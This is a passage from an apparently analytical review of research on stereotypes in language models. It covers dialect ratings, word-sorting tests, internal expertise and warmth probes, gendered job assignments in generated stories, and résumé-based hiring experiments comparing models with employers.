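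People rated Straattaal 45 points further towards "with migration background" than standard Dutch, 36 points further towards low social class and 44 points further towards "negative". GPT-5.1's gaps on the same scales were 50, 45 and 10 points. Its ratings of who speaks Straattaal were therefore close to people's, but it rated the variety itself much less negatively.

Part of that difference comes from the instructions, because the models' averages combine prompts that stated no perspective with prompts to answer as a Straattaal user or as a non-user. When answering as users, the models rated Straattaal more positively than standard Dutch. Together, the estimates for the seven models imply a gap of about 25 points when the prompt gave no perspective, still well below people's 44. The models also exaggerated the difference between users and non-users, with ratings 68 points apart, compared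 with 21 for actual users and non-users.

GPT-5.1's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with people's when the researchers treated the ratings of each variety separately. The correlations for the gaps between the two varieties ranged from −0.54 to 0.71 across models. Those figures are uncertain because they are based on only six attributes. But a model's ratings of each variety can evidently correlate with people's without reproducing the difference between varieties, which is what matters for a stereotype.

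The Dutch study also complicates the idea that models avoid expressing a stereotype when the prompt names the group. In a separate word-sorting test, the link between Straattaal and migrants became stronger when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups. Oldenhof and colleagues cite a study of German dialects that found the same. But naming African Americans made the models' descriptions of them more positive. Developers may have trained models much more carefully on questions about race in the United States than on Dutch and German dialects. Many Straattaal speakers also do have a migration background, which may make models less likely to avoid that association than one with "lazy".

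### Sorting words

Bai and colleagues modelled their word-sorting test on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and names by pressing one of two keys. Someone who associates women with the home should respond faster when women's names and words about the home share a key than when they don't. Researchers infer the association from speed, so people do not have to state it.

Language models do not have meaningful reaction times, so Bai and colleagues simply ask them to sort. A prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score compares the words that went with each label:

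score = (stereotypical words for A / all words for A) + (stereotypical words for B / all words for B) − 1

A score of 1 means that the model sorted every word according to the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means a complete reversal. In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave five of the seven humanities to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When it sorted 16 pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it gave every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant one to "black", for a score of 1.

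Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes, and the average score was in the stereotypical direction for 19 of them.

| Category | Main results |
|---|---|
| Race | Strongest overall; models linked "black" with unpleasant words, guilt and weapons; no bias for Asian or Hispanic names |
| Gender and sexuality | Models linked women with home, humanities and powerlessness; gay people came out favourably |
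| Health and age | Stronger for disability and old age than for mental illness or body weight |
| Religion | Small negative associations |

For race, the bias was strongest with the labels "black" and "dark" and weaker with African names. In English, people also use "black" and "dark" for gloomy or bad things that have nothing to do with race, and a model could have learned that usage separately from any stereotype about people.

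Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training made the bias in word sorting stronger. When a word such as "black" was ambiguous, post-trained models were less likely than those without post-training to represent race in their early layers. Sun and colleagues argue that the models therefore fail to activate the habits that would prevent a biased answer, and they reduced the bias by making the models represent race more strongly. But if a model does not treat "black" as a race, its answer may partly be about the colour, which would make it weaker evidence of a racial stereotype.

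The test also fits the theory of warmth and competence poorly. For several stereotypes, including the one about age, it measures only whether a model associates a group with good or bad words, so it can't show whether the model shares people's mixed stereotype of older people.

### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

Anyone asked to divide "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben, knowing nothing else about them, has little to go on except the stereotype, and may use it because the task seems to call for it. A high score may therefore show only that a model knows the stereotype, as with an answer to a survey question about society's views.

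Oldenhof and colleagues tested this objection by giving the sorting task to 40 Dutch speakers, who assigned Straattaal and standard Dutch words to names with and without a migration background. Their average score was 0.84, similar to the scores of Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.87) and GPT-5.1 (0.80) on a longer list. In 100 of the 160 completed tasks, participants followed the stereotype for every word. The researchers think people noticed the two kinds of words and deliberately applied a rule. If so, the test doesn't measure automatic associations even in people.

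Bai and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that a model with no associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype, and they do not claim that their test measures anything unconscious. They treat the score as a warning sign and defend it mainly by arguing that it predicts what a model does when it has to choose between people.

To show this, they had models write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them. GPT-4 tended to have Ben lead a management workshop and Julia lead one on weddings. It was also more likely to recommend the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. They then had GPT-4 sort words and make a related decision in the same prompt. Each one-point increase in the sorting score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by 2.68. If the probability of such a decision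 were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 60% at a score of 0.43 and 73% at a score of 1.

This relationship only partly resolves the objection. GPT-4 had its own sorted list in its context when it made the decision, so it may have been staying consistent with what it had just written. The scores also failed to predict some biased decisions. The models showed no bias when sorting words for Asian and Hispanic names, yet GPT-4 recommended applicants with such names for lower-status jobs.

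The decisions, like the sorting, were comparative. When GPT-4 saw only one person and answered yes or no, the bias was smaller. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. So the stereotype affects some choices, especially when a model has to give one person the better role and the other the worse one, but a high sorting score does not show that it will affect every decision.

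### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for stereotypes without relying on a model's answers. A model represents each piece of text it reads as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Fuentes and Mueller collected these vectors for sentences from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and from beginners. They then subtracted the beginners' average vector from the experts' average. The result, **e**, is a direction from "beginner" towards "expert".

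They then added a description of the user to a question and measured how far the model's vector for the end of the text, **h**, lay in that direction:

*E* = **h** · **e** / ‖**e**‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and ‖**e**‖ is the length of **e**. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, **e** is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and **h** is (2, 1), so the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. A higher score should mean that the model represents the user as more expert. Wu and colleagues also probed a model's internal representations, but their probes predicted scores for named groups rather than for individual users.

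Some checks support this reading. Scores were higher for adults than for children, and for users whose occupation matched the question. When the researchers added **e** to the vectors of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the models answered in more complex language. In a separate test with 111 résumés, Gemma-2-2B accepted 49.6% of applicants normally, 74.6% when the researchers shifted its vectors towards expertise, and 24.8% when they shifted them away from it. But in Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so that model probably relied on something else.

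Next, Fuentes and Mueller changed only the user's gender, race or income. They report that these details shifted the expertise score more than they shifted the reading level of the answers. But the shifts did not consistently follow human stereotypes. Gemma-2-2B gave lower scores to Hispanic and Asian users than to White and Black ones, although Americans stereotype Asians as highly competent. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. When the prompt combined race and gender, its scores were highest for Black and Hispanic women and considerably lower for White men.

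Post-training may have produced some of this reversal. Base and instruction-tuned models usually ranked the groups in a similar order, but White users scored low only in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Fuentes and Mueller note that other researchers have found that post-training pushed models' choices against the usual stereotypes.

The statistical evidence for hidden race and gender bias is weaker than the paper's main argument suggests. The caption of the chart comparing expertise scores and reading levels reports no significant differences by gender or race, without specifying whether this applies to both measures. Elsewhere, the paper describes substantial gaps in the scores. For the hiring test, the main text concludes that internal signals differ between groups even though hiring rates do not, but the appendix reports no significant differences in either. In Gemma-2-9B, the average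 expertise scores for Black and White men and women all fell between 67.01 and 67.28.

Income had a clearer effect. Instruction-tuned models tended to give simpler answers to users who described themselves as low-income than to those who said they had a high income. Yet Gemma-2-9B's expertise scores for low-income users were high, so its answers to them should have been more complex if the scores captured everything the model inferred about a user's ability. Researchers can change a model's behavior by manipulating the expertise direction, but the direction does not reliably predict which users the model will treat as less able.

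### Warmth and competence in the writer's words

Deas and McKeown's study comes closer to Fiske and colleagues' theory because it measures both warmth and competence. After finding that models' stated impressions were unreliable, the researchers used about 275,000 messages that each model had written as imaginary users. They trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was meant to be warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. The best probes were right about 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. Four people who compared pairs of messages mostly agreed with the intended traits, so the way the models portrayed warmth and competence broadly matched these people's judgments.

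The researchers then applied the probes to real tweets. In Llama-3.1 8B, the more strongly a tweet resembled African American English, the lower it scored on competence (correlation −0.52) and warmth (−0.32). In texts matched for content, the gap was again much clearer for competence than for warmth. Similarly, the largest penalties in the 2026 ratings were on education and professional tone.

Informal writing could explain part of the result. The messages that models wrote for incompetent users contained misspellings and words such as "gonna", which are common in casual writing and overlap with features of African American English. Tweets in both dialects also scored low. The probes may therefore have learned to detect casual language. This would still put speakers of African American English at a disadvantage if a model treats casual language as a sign of incompetence.

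Some evidence suggests that these impressions matter in ordinary use. In 2,000 real conversations, users whose first message scored lower for warmth or competence tended to receive worse answers, as rated by a larger model. Low competence scores also correlated with more hedging in the answers. The impressions may not have caused these differences, since a vague or badly written question is harder to answer well whoever asks it. Deas and McKeown adjusted for message length but not clarity.

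## Which jobs models suggest for which people

In the word-sorting tests, models divided fixed lists of words between groups. Other researchers let the model write freely. They ask it many times for a profile, a story or career advice, and count which jobs go with which groups. The prompt gives almost no information about the person, so the model fills the gaps from its own associations.

Some researchers name a group and record which job the model assigns, while others name a job and record whether the model makes the character a man or a woman. The same output can look extreme by one method and ordinary by the other.

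### Early comparisons with the American workforce

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had the small version of GPT-2, an early base model, fill in the job in prompts such as "The woman works as a", and collected 396,000 completions. Sixteen jobs accounted for half of the completions about men, but only eight accounted for half of those about women. GPT-2 gave "nurse" as the job for 11% of the women, while the real figure for American women was about 4%.

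The researchers then estimated women's share of each job and compared it with official figures for 44 jobs. GPT-2's ranking of the jobs by women's share was similar to the official one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.628, which means the two rankings agreed on about 81% of pairs of jobs. But GPT-2 understated how segregated each job is, even though it exaggerated how few jobs women do. It overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points on average in jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, and understated it by 6.5 points where more than three quarters are.

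*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off. The prompts gave the friend's pronouns and usually a country the friend might have to return to. In two of the three prompt wordings, ChatGPT suggested driving, warehouse and labouring jobs to men more often than to women, by over 20 percentage points. LLaMA's largest gender gap was under 10 points.

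ChatGPT's median suggested salary for Mexican men was $30,000, compared with at least $87,000 for men from every other country in the study. But when the prompt mentioned no country, the median for men was only $33,000. Someone who needs a job to stay in the United States may sound like a skilled worker on a visa, and ChatGPT may have made that association for every nationality except Mexican.

For job titles that exactly matched those in official 2021 statistics, ChatGPT often suggested male-dominated jobs more to men than to women. LLaMA mostly did the same, but it slightly favoured women for police officer and engineer. Both models matched the real gender makeup of jobs more closely than the real pay gap between men and women, which they understated.

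### Reproducing, exaggerating or correcting

About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women. If a model writes 100 stories, each about one nurse, and 87 of the nurses are women, it reproduces this imbalance. If 99 are women, it exaggerates the imbalance, and if 50 are, it corrects it. Kirk and colleagues distinguish these three cases, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how the model arrived at it.

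If women make up 87% of the people for whom a model suggests nursing, the model could be matching the workforce, or matching people's beliefs if people also guess about 87%. If women make up 50%, the model could have no association between nursing and gender, or its developers could have trained it to balance the genders.

Even 99 need not mean that the model has an exaggerated association. Developers and users can adjust a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its own probabilities. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. If "she" and "he" have probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13 and nothing else is possible, the probability of "she" becomes:

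0.87² / (0.87² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.98

A model whose probabilities exactly matched the workforce would then write about women 98% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it would write about women every time.

### Names and stated identities

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to write profiles of people, including their occupations. Some prompts gave only a name, and others stated the person's gender, race or generation. Given only names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of the men engineers. It gave the women a wider range of jobs, mainly teacher (24.4%), engineer (22.2%) and executive (21.4%).

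Claude gave the job of engineer to 95.2% of men and 22.2% of women. The figure for men is far higher than in reality, since most men are not engineers. But the study used equal numbers of men and women, so women made up 22.2 / (95.2 + 22.2), or 19%, of Claude's engineers, which is much less unusual because real engineers are also mostly men. Claude seems to have used engineer as a default job, which it gave to almost every man but to far fewer women.

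When the prompt stated the person's gender, Claude made all the men and 80% of the women engineers, which cut the gap from 73 points to 20. Stating race had the opposite effect in GPT-4o-mini, which made 6% of people with Asian names software engineers but 92% of people whom the prompt called Asian. The share of Black people it made community organisers rose from 26% when only names indicated race to 64% when the prompt stated it. These figures come from only 50 profiles per group, but the differences are too large to be chance. The race results complicate the finding from dialect studies that models stereotype Black Americans less when a prompt states their race.

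Names chosen to signal race can also unintentionally signal religion, and some models evidently respond to both. GPT-4o-mini described 80% of the people with supposedly White names as Jewish, and Llama 3.1 gave 24% of them the job of rabbi.

Some of these jobs fit the stereotype content model better than others. Software engineering fits the stereotype of Asian Americans as highly competent. Community organising suggests political commitment more than warmth or competence, so it fits Koch and colleagues' emphasis on beliefs better. All four models suggested teaching most often for baby boomers, and survey respondents see teachers as both warm and competent. This matches the stereotype of older people as warm but not the stereotype of them as incompetent. Wang, Brignac and colleagues did not compare the jobs with workforce data, so their results cannot show whether the models exaggerated real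 differences.

Newer models do not necessarily tie jobs less closely to identity. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, had 12 models each invent 10,000 people, in batches of 20 "diverse user profiles". They measured the link between identity and occupation with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link), and rescaled it so that values above 1 pass a conventional threshold for a large effect.

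| Link with occupation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Ethnicity | 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.37 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.16 |

All three links were weaker in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5 but stronger again in GPT-5. However, Cramér's V measures only the strength of a link and ignores its direction. It would be just as high if a model made most nurses men and most engineers women, so the rise does not mean GPT-5 is closer to human stereotypes.

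Most of the models put many gay, lesbian and bisexual characters in creative work and few in engineering, which is a familiar stereotype. But the three GPT-5 models gave software and IT jobs to 22.3% of gay characters and 26.0% of bisexual ones, compared with 16.7% of heterosexual ones. In earlier GPT models, heterosexual characters were the most likely to get these jobs. A model can therefore link a group strongly to certain jobs without following an obvious human stereotype.

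### More women, but a similar order of jobs

When a prompt names a job but not a gender, recent models tend to write about women. In the stories Chen and colleagues collected from models, women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. The older GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model that Kirk and colleagues tested, made 82% of its main characters men. Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the change, but GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in its size and training text.

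In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested one model, Olmo 3 7B, before post-training and after each of its three stages. They collected 9,600 of the model's stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third.

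Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women in a job from 50% in the base model to about 76%, or from 5% to about 14%. The same change in odds can therefore produce many more women in a mixed job while leaving carpenters mostly men. After post-training, male-dominated jobs were still the least likely to have women characters.

Post-training cannot fully explain why women are overrepresented, because the base model already gave them a larger share than they have in the American workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations. The researchers also had to prompt the base model differently, by giving it the opening of a story to continue, so some of the increase in women's share after the first stage may come from the change in prompt.

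*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested which pronouns 22 models used for 40 occupations, sorted by American labour statistics. Almost all the models overused "she" for female-typed jobs, while "he" dominated for male-typed ones.

### Telling beliefs from the workforce

A model's ranking of jobs could come from the makeup of the real workforce or from people's beliefs about it. The two are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell which one explains the ranking.

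Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, compared four models' choices with human ratings of jobs and with workforce figures. They gave the models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. When the pronoun was "he", the models' choices correlated more strongly with the human ratings (tau = 0.67) than with the workforce figures (tau = 0.50). For "she", the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.46. Chen and colleagues' models were also closer to human ratings than to workforce figures, by an average of 0.08.

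These results suggest that models match people's beliefs slightly better than they match the actual workforce, but both studies used the same human ratings from 2003. Models learn from text written over many years, so they and the ratings could both reflect an older workforce. Official statistics are also less detailed than the ratings. For example, they group writers and authors together, while the ratings treat them separately. This could lower a model's agreement with the statistics even if it had learned nothing from people's beliefs.

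A stronger test would use jobs where people's beliefs differ from the actual workforce. In Britain, for example, women make up 75% of waiters in official figures, but people estimate 45%. One such job is not enough, because many models raise the share of women in almost every job. If a model made 70% of waiters women, that could reflect the workforce, or it could reflect people's beliefs plus 25 points from this general tendency.

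Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing waiters with a job that has the same official share but no such gap in beliefs. The table shows what two hypothetical models would produce if each added 20 points to every job.

| Job | Official share of women | Believed share | Model following the workforce | Model following beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | 75% | 45% | 95% | 65% |
| Comparison job | 75% | 75% | 95% | 95% |

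The extra 20 points affect both jobs equally, so only the difference between them matters. The model following the workforce treats the jobs alike, while the one following beliefs gives waiters 30 points fewer women. With many jobs, researchers could fit an equation:

model's share = *a* + *b* × believed share + *c* × official share

Here *a* captures any general tendency to add women, *b* measures how closely the model's output follows people's beliefs, and *c* measures how closely it follows the workforce. The estimates of *b* and *c* will be reliable only if the list includes enough jobs where beliefs and the workforce differ. Such jobs may be scarce if, as social role theory holds, people form their beliefs partly by seeing who does which jobs.

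Neither Kotek and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues chose their jobs this way. Kotek and colleagues paired jobs that people see as male with jobs they see as female, such as carpenter and interior decorator. Gadhia and colleagues did include jobs where the base model's output did not match the makeup of the workforce, but they did not collect people's beliefs about those jobs. So the evidence that models follow people's beliefs more than the makeup of the workforce is only suggestive.

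### Students writing with a stereotyping assistant

Stereotyped career suggestions could also influence the people who read them. In the *Contaminated Collaboration* experiment, 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for a fictional student after reading a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the student's name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, some used a neutral assistant, and some used an assistant instructed to suggest stereotypical jobs. Both assistants ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

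A plan counted as stereotypical if the fictional student's gender had a clear majority in the recommended job, according to American workforce data. By this measure, 71.4% of the plans students wrote with the biased assistant were stereotypical, compared with 45.0% of those written without an assistant and 39.0% of those written with the neutral assistant. Plans the biased model wrote by itself were stereotypical 74.0% of the time, only slightly more often than those students wrote with its help.

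Participants using the neutral assistant recommended male-typed jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. The measure counts those jobs as stereotypical only for men, so the 39.0% does not mean that the neutral assistant treated men and women differently in 39% of cases. The clearest change was in the plans for women, where participants recommended female-typed jobs in 15% of plans with the neutral assistant and 70% with the biased one.

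The biased assistant also changed how participants described women. The share of sentences that portrayed them as independent or achieving was 48%, compared with 64% in the neutral group. Descriptions of men did not change significantly. None of the 42 participants who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

The experiment shows that a model's stereotypes can pass into people's writing, but the researchers put those stereotypes into the model. An ordinary assistant might stereotype less and so pass on fewer stereotypes. The neutral assistant also differed from an ordinary one, because it was instructed to consider only experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes.

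### From invented people to qualified applicants

Stories and profiles show which jobs a model associates with a group when the prompt includes little other information. An applicant's résumé supplies many of the details the model would otherwise have to make up, and a control test by Kotek and colleagues shows how much added information can matter. When they added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models identified the right person 97% to 99% of the time, even when the jobs went against the stereotype. The names let the models answer without relying on the association, although they still had it.

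The neutral assistant in the student experiment is a closer comparison, because it saw a biography with relevant experience. On its own, it recommended male-typed jobs for 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. Its instructions may explain part of this equal treatment, so a model without them could behave differently.

A model suggesting careers also doesn't have to reject anyone. It can suggest engineering to both a man and a woman, while an employer with one vacancy has to choose between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profiles therefore do not show that it would prefer a man over a woman with the same engineering degree, and the many women lawyers in Chen and colleagues' stories do not show that those models would prefer women for a job at a law firm.

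## Whom models choose to hire

In a hiring test, researchers give the model an applicant's qualifications with a signal of gender, race or another group, and record its decision. They then change only the signal and ask again, as in a correspondence study of employers.

The tests vary in ways that affect the results. Some state the applicant's group, while others imply it with a name or a hobby. Some show the model one applicant, others show two, and one large study supplied no résumé. Depending on the test, models preferred women, preferred men or showed no measurable preference.

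### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

The most detailed comparison of models with employers comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 20 instruction-tuned models and nine base models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they used official data on typical education, experience and skills to generate 100 applicants, and wrote a résumé for each. Every résumé had eight versions, one for each combination of man or woman, Black or White, and disabled or not. A block near the top stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status.

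The models chose between two different applicants, so one was usually better qualified. To separate the effect of qualifications from that of demographics, the researchers fitted this equation:

log(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

The sum covers gender, race, disability, education, work experience, grades, skills and position in the prompt. The weight for gender is the change in the log odds when A is a woman, B is a man and everything else is equal. With two candidates, the odds are one candidate's chance of selection divided by the other's, so this weight is also a log discrimination ratio. A log ratio of *x* corresponds to a percentage difference of (e<sup>*x*</sup> − 1) × 100. The weight for women is 0.123, a difference of 13% in their favour.

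| Comparison | Instruction-tuned models | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +0.123 (13% more) | +0.040 (4% more) |
| Black and White applicants | +0.088 (9% more) | −0.379 (32% fewer) |
| Disabled and non-disabled applicants | −0.060 (6% fewer) | −0.530 (41% fewer) |

Models and employers both favoured women slightly, and this preference appeared in all 20 instruction-tuned models. Both also disadvantaged disabled applicants, but the models' penalty was far smaller overall, and some models favoured disabled applicants. Employers disadvantaged Black applicants, whereas 18 of the 20 models favoured them. The employers' figures come from the 2023 journal version of the meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues and differ slightly from those in the 2021 version.

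These preferences are modest: the average model would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. Wang and colleagues compare the woman's advantage to about one extra year of education. But the models gave much more weight to work experience than to education, so by the same calculation her advantage equals less than three months of work experience.

The gap between models and employers also depends on which hiring experiment is used for comparison. A large experiment on Fortune 500 companies found a log ratio of only about −0.09 for Black applicants, and an American experiment on disability found about −0.30. Using the Fortune 500 figure shrinks the gap on race from 0.47 to 0.18, although models still lean in the opposite direction from employers.

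The résumés also stated each applicant's race, whereas American employers usually have to guess it from a name. Naming the group may have drawn a more favourable response, as in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, and this could explain part of the advantage for Black applicants.

### Are base models less biased?

The researchers could compare ten of the instruction-tuned models with their base versions. Post-training raised the log ratio for women from 0.026 to 0.126 and for Black applicants from 0.019 to 0.096, about fivefold in each case. It changed the ratio for disabled applicants from −0.035 to −0.087. These figures seem to show that base models are nearly unbiased and that post-training creates most of the bias.

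But the base models barely responded to qualifications either. The fitted weights imply that when one of two otherwise equal applicants has three more years of experience, an average base model picks that applicant 57% of the time, compared with 83% for an average instruction-tuned model. A model that chooses almost at random will show only small effects of any applicant characteristic, whatever associations it has learned.

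A fairer test compares the size of the demographic effects with the size of the qualification effects. In the base models, the effects of being a woman and of being Black were about 20% as large as in the matched instruction-tuned models. The percentages for the five qualifications were similar, at 22% to 30%. The figure for disability was 40%, so relative to qualifications, base models penalised disability more heavily than the instruction-tuned models did.

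Dividing each demographic weight by the weight of one year of education shows the same pattern:

| Effect, in years of education | Base models | Matched instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Being Black | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Being disabled | −1.6 | −0.9 |

An applicant cares about the chance of being chosen, which post-training makes more dependent on demographics. The relative measure is more useful for judging whether the base model had already learned an association, because post-training also teaches the model to do the task. By that measure, most of the preference for women and Black applicants was already present in the base model, and post-training reduced the relative penalty for disability. These results contradict the claim that base models are nearly unbiased, though base models' choices are too noisy for the exact ratios to be reliable.

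The base models' small average effects also hide variation between jobs. These models showed no preference between women and men in the occupations with the lowest share of women, but favoured women by a log ratio of about 0.05 in those with the highest share, a statistically significant trend. For instruction-tuned models, the log ratio rose from about 0.10 to 0.14, but that trend was not significant. Post-training seems to have raised women's chances by a similar amount in every kind of job, much as it did in the stories Gadhia and colleagues collected.

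### Pay and missing work experience

Instruction-tuned models favored women more as pay rose, whereas women's advantage should have shrunk if the models shared a stereotype of women as less suited to high-status work. In an occupation with a typical share of women, the fitted advantage was about 10% where pay was one standard deviation below average and 15% where it was one standard deviation above. In the matched pairs, base models showed no significant pay trend, so the trend in instruction-tuned models appeared during post-training.

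The advantage for Black applicants also seemed to grow with pay, but this result narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance. The disability penalty did not vary significantly with pay. It was larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, rising from about 4% at the bottom of the range to 9% at the top. A model that had only learned where disabled people work should have shown a smaller penalty in those occupations.

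Some applicants had no work experience, so their résumés lacked the descriptions that revealed their skills. For these applicants, women's advantage fell from about 15% to 10%, and the disability penalty rose from 7% to 11%. Models also gave extra credit for skills to women, Black applicants and disabled applicants. Wang and colleagues compare this with statistical discrimination, in which employers fill gaps in an application with their expectations about the applicant's group.

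This pattern is weak evidence that the models were applying the human stereotype of disabled people as less competent. That stereotype would produce the pattern, since evidence of skill matters more when the expectation is low. But the same pattern appeared for women, whom the models favoured overall and whom Americans rate fairly high on competence.

### What Olmo 3's post-training data contains

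The researchers examined the safety examples in Olmo 3's post-training data to explain why post-training treated disability differently. Another language model labelled the examples, and its labels agreed with human checks at least 98% of the time. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider for content about how people perceive or treat each group. Disability had 22% fewer examples of this kind than gender and 33% fewer than race. It had 34% fewer examples that advocated equality than gender and 40% fewer than race.

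They also measured how stating each characteristic affected the model's internal leaning towards choosing an applicant. By the last layer of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training had raised that leaning by 0.440 for Black applicants and 0.267 for women, and lowered it slightly, by 0.083, for disabled applicants.

This fits the idea that developers correct the biases they write examples about. But there are only three groups to compare, and disability differs from the other two in many ways. For instance, it can affect whether someone can do a particular job, and American law requires employers to accommodate it. Race also had more equality content than gender, yet across all the instruction-tuned models women had the larger advantage. To show that the data caused the difference, researchers would have to post-train the same base model with more examples about disability and see whether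 the penalty shrank.

### Choosing between Mr X and Ms X

The results differ when the model has almost no information about the applicants. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real English-language advertisements from an Indian government job portal. They showed each advertisement to six fairly small open models and asked whether to interview Mr X or Ms X, who were equally qualified. The models saw no résumés, so only the job could guide their choice.

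The first two columns of figures below show how often each model chose Ms X, first with the original wording and then with the order of the two names reversed. The last column compares pay in the jobs where a model chose the woman with pay in the jobs where it chose the man. For this comparison, the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half of the advertisements.

| Model | Chose Ms X | Names reversed | Pay in women's jobs |
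|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 48% lower |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 16% higher |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 9% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 9% lower |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 13% lower |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 57% lower |

Three of the six models favoured women with the original wording and four did with the names reversed, although the paper's abstract says that most of the models tend to favour men. Ministral went from almost always choosing the man to almost always choosing the woman when the names were reversed, so its overall rate doesn't show whether it favours men or women. Only Llama 3.1 and Qwen gave stable answers, and both favoured men.

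Once the researchers had equalised the overall rates, five of the six models chose women for lower-paid jobs. Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend. Before that adjustment, Llama 3.1 showed a small pay gap that disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs, which suggests that the gap came from sorting women into different occupations and types of contract.

Llama 3.1's choices followed occupational stereotypes. It chose the woman for 31% of jobs in construction, 47% in community and social service and 50% in personal care. About 2% of the advertisements asked for a man or a woman, so the researchers could compare the model's choices with employers' stated preferences. The share of jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women had a correlation with the share of advertisements requesting women of 0.84 across broad groups of occupations and 0.48 across detailed occupations. Llama 3.1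 still favored women for some occupations more than others when the researchers left out the advertisements that stated a preference.

The wording of the advertisements affected the model's choices in a pattern that partly matches the distinction between warmth and competence. Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned empathy, sincerity or motivating others, and the man when it mentioned aggression, supervision or advanced computing. It also favoured men when advertisements mentioned cooking and hospitality or set requirements about height and skin complexion, which fits the distinction less well.

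The model's gendered words did not closely match those of employers either. The researchers scored each word by how strongly it predicted that the model would select a woman. These scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with results from an earlier study of Indian employers' gender requests. Llama 3.1 had learned roughly which occupations employers consider male or female, but not which words they associate with each gender.

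### Pairs of matched CVs

Stereotypes had less effect when the model could read CVs. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model then compared the same CVs with the names swapped. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. This is a log ratio of about 0.28, more than twice the figure in Wang and colleagues' study. Every model chose women more often, by a statistically significant margin.

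The difference disappeared when "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names, with the labels alternating between the woman and the man. This confirms that the names caused the preference and that the CVs had not accidentally favoured one gender.

The models preferred women in all 70 professions, although the result for carpenters was not statistically significant. The preference was stronger in professions with more women, with a correlation of 0.48. The models appear to combine a general preference for women with a smaller influence from the gender of the people who usually do the job. The stories that models write show a similar combination.

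The general preference for women almost vanished when the models scored each CV alone from 1 to 10. Women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. When the models chose between CVs, the order affected their choice more than gender did, and they picked the first CV 63.5% of the time. Rozado balanced the order, so it does not explain the preference for women, but it could bias the results for an employer who lists applicants in only one order.

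### Languages and hobbies in Singapore

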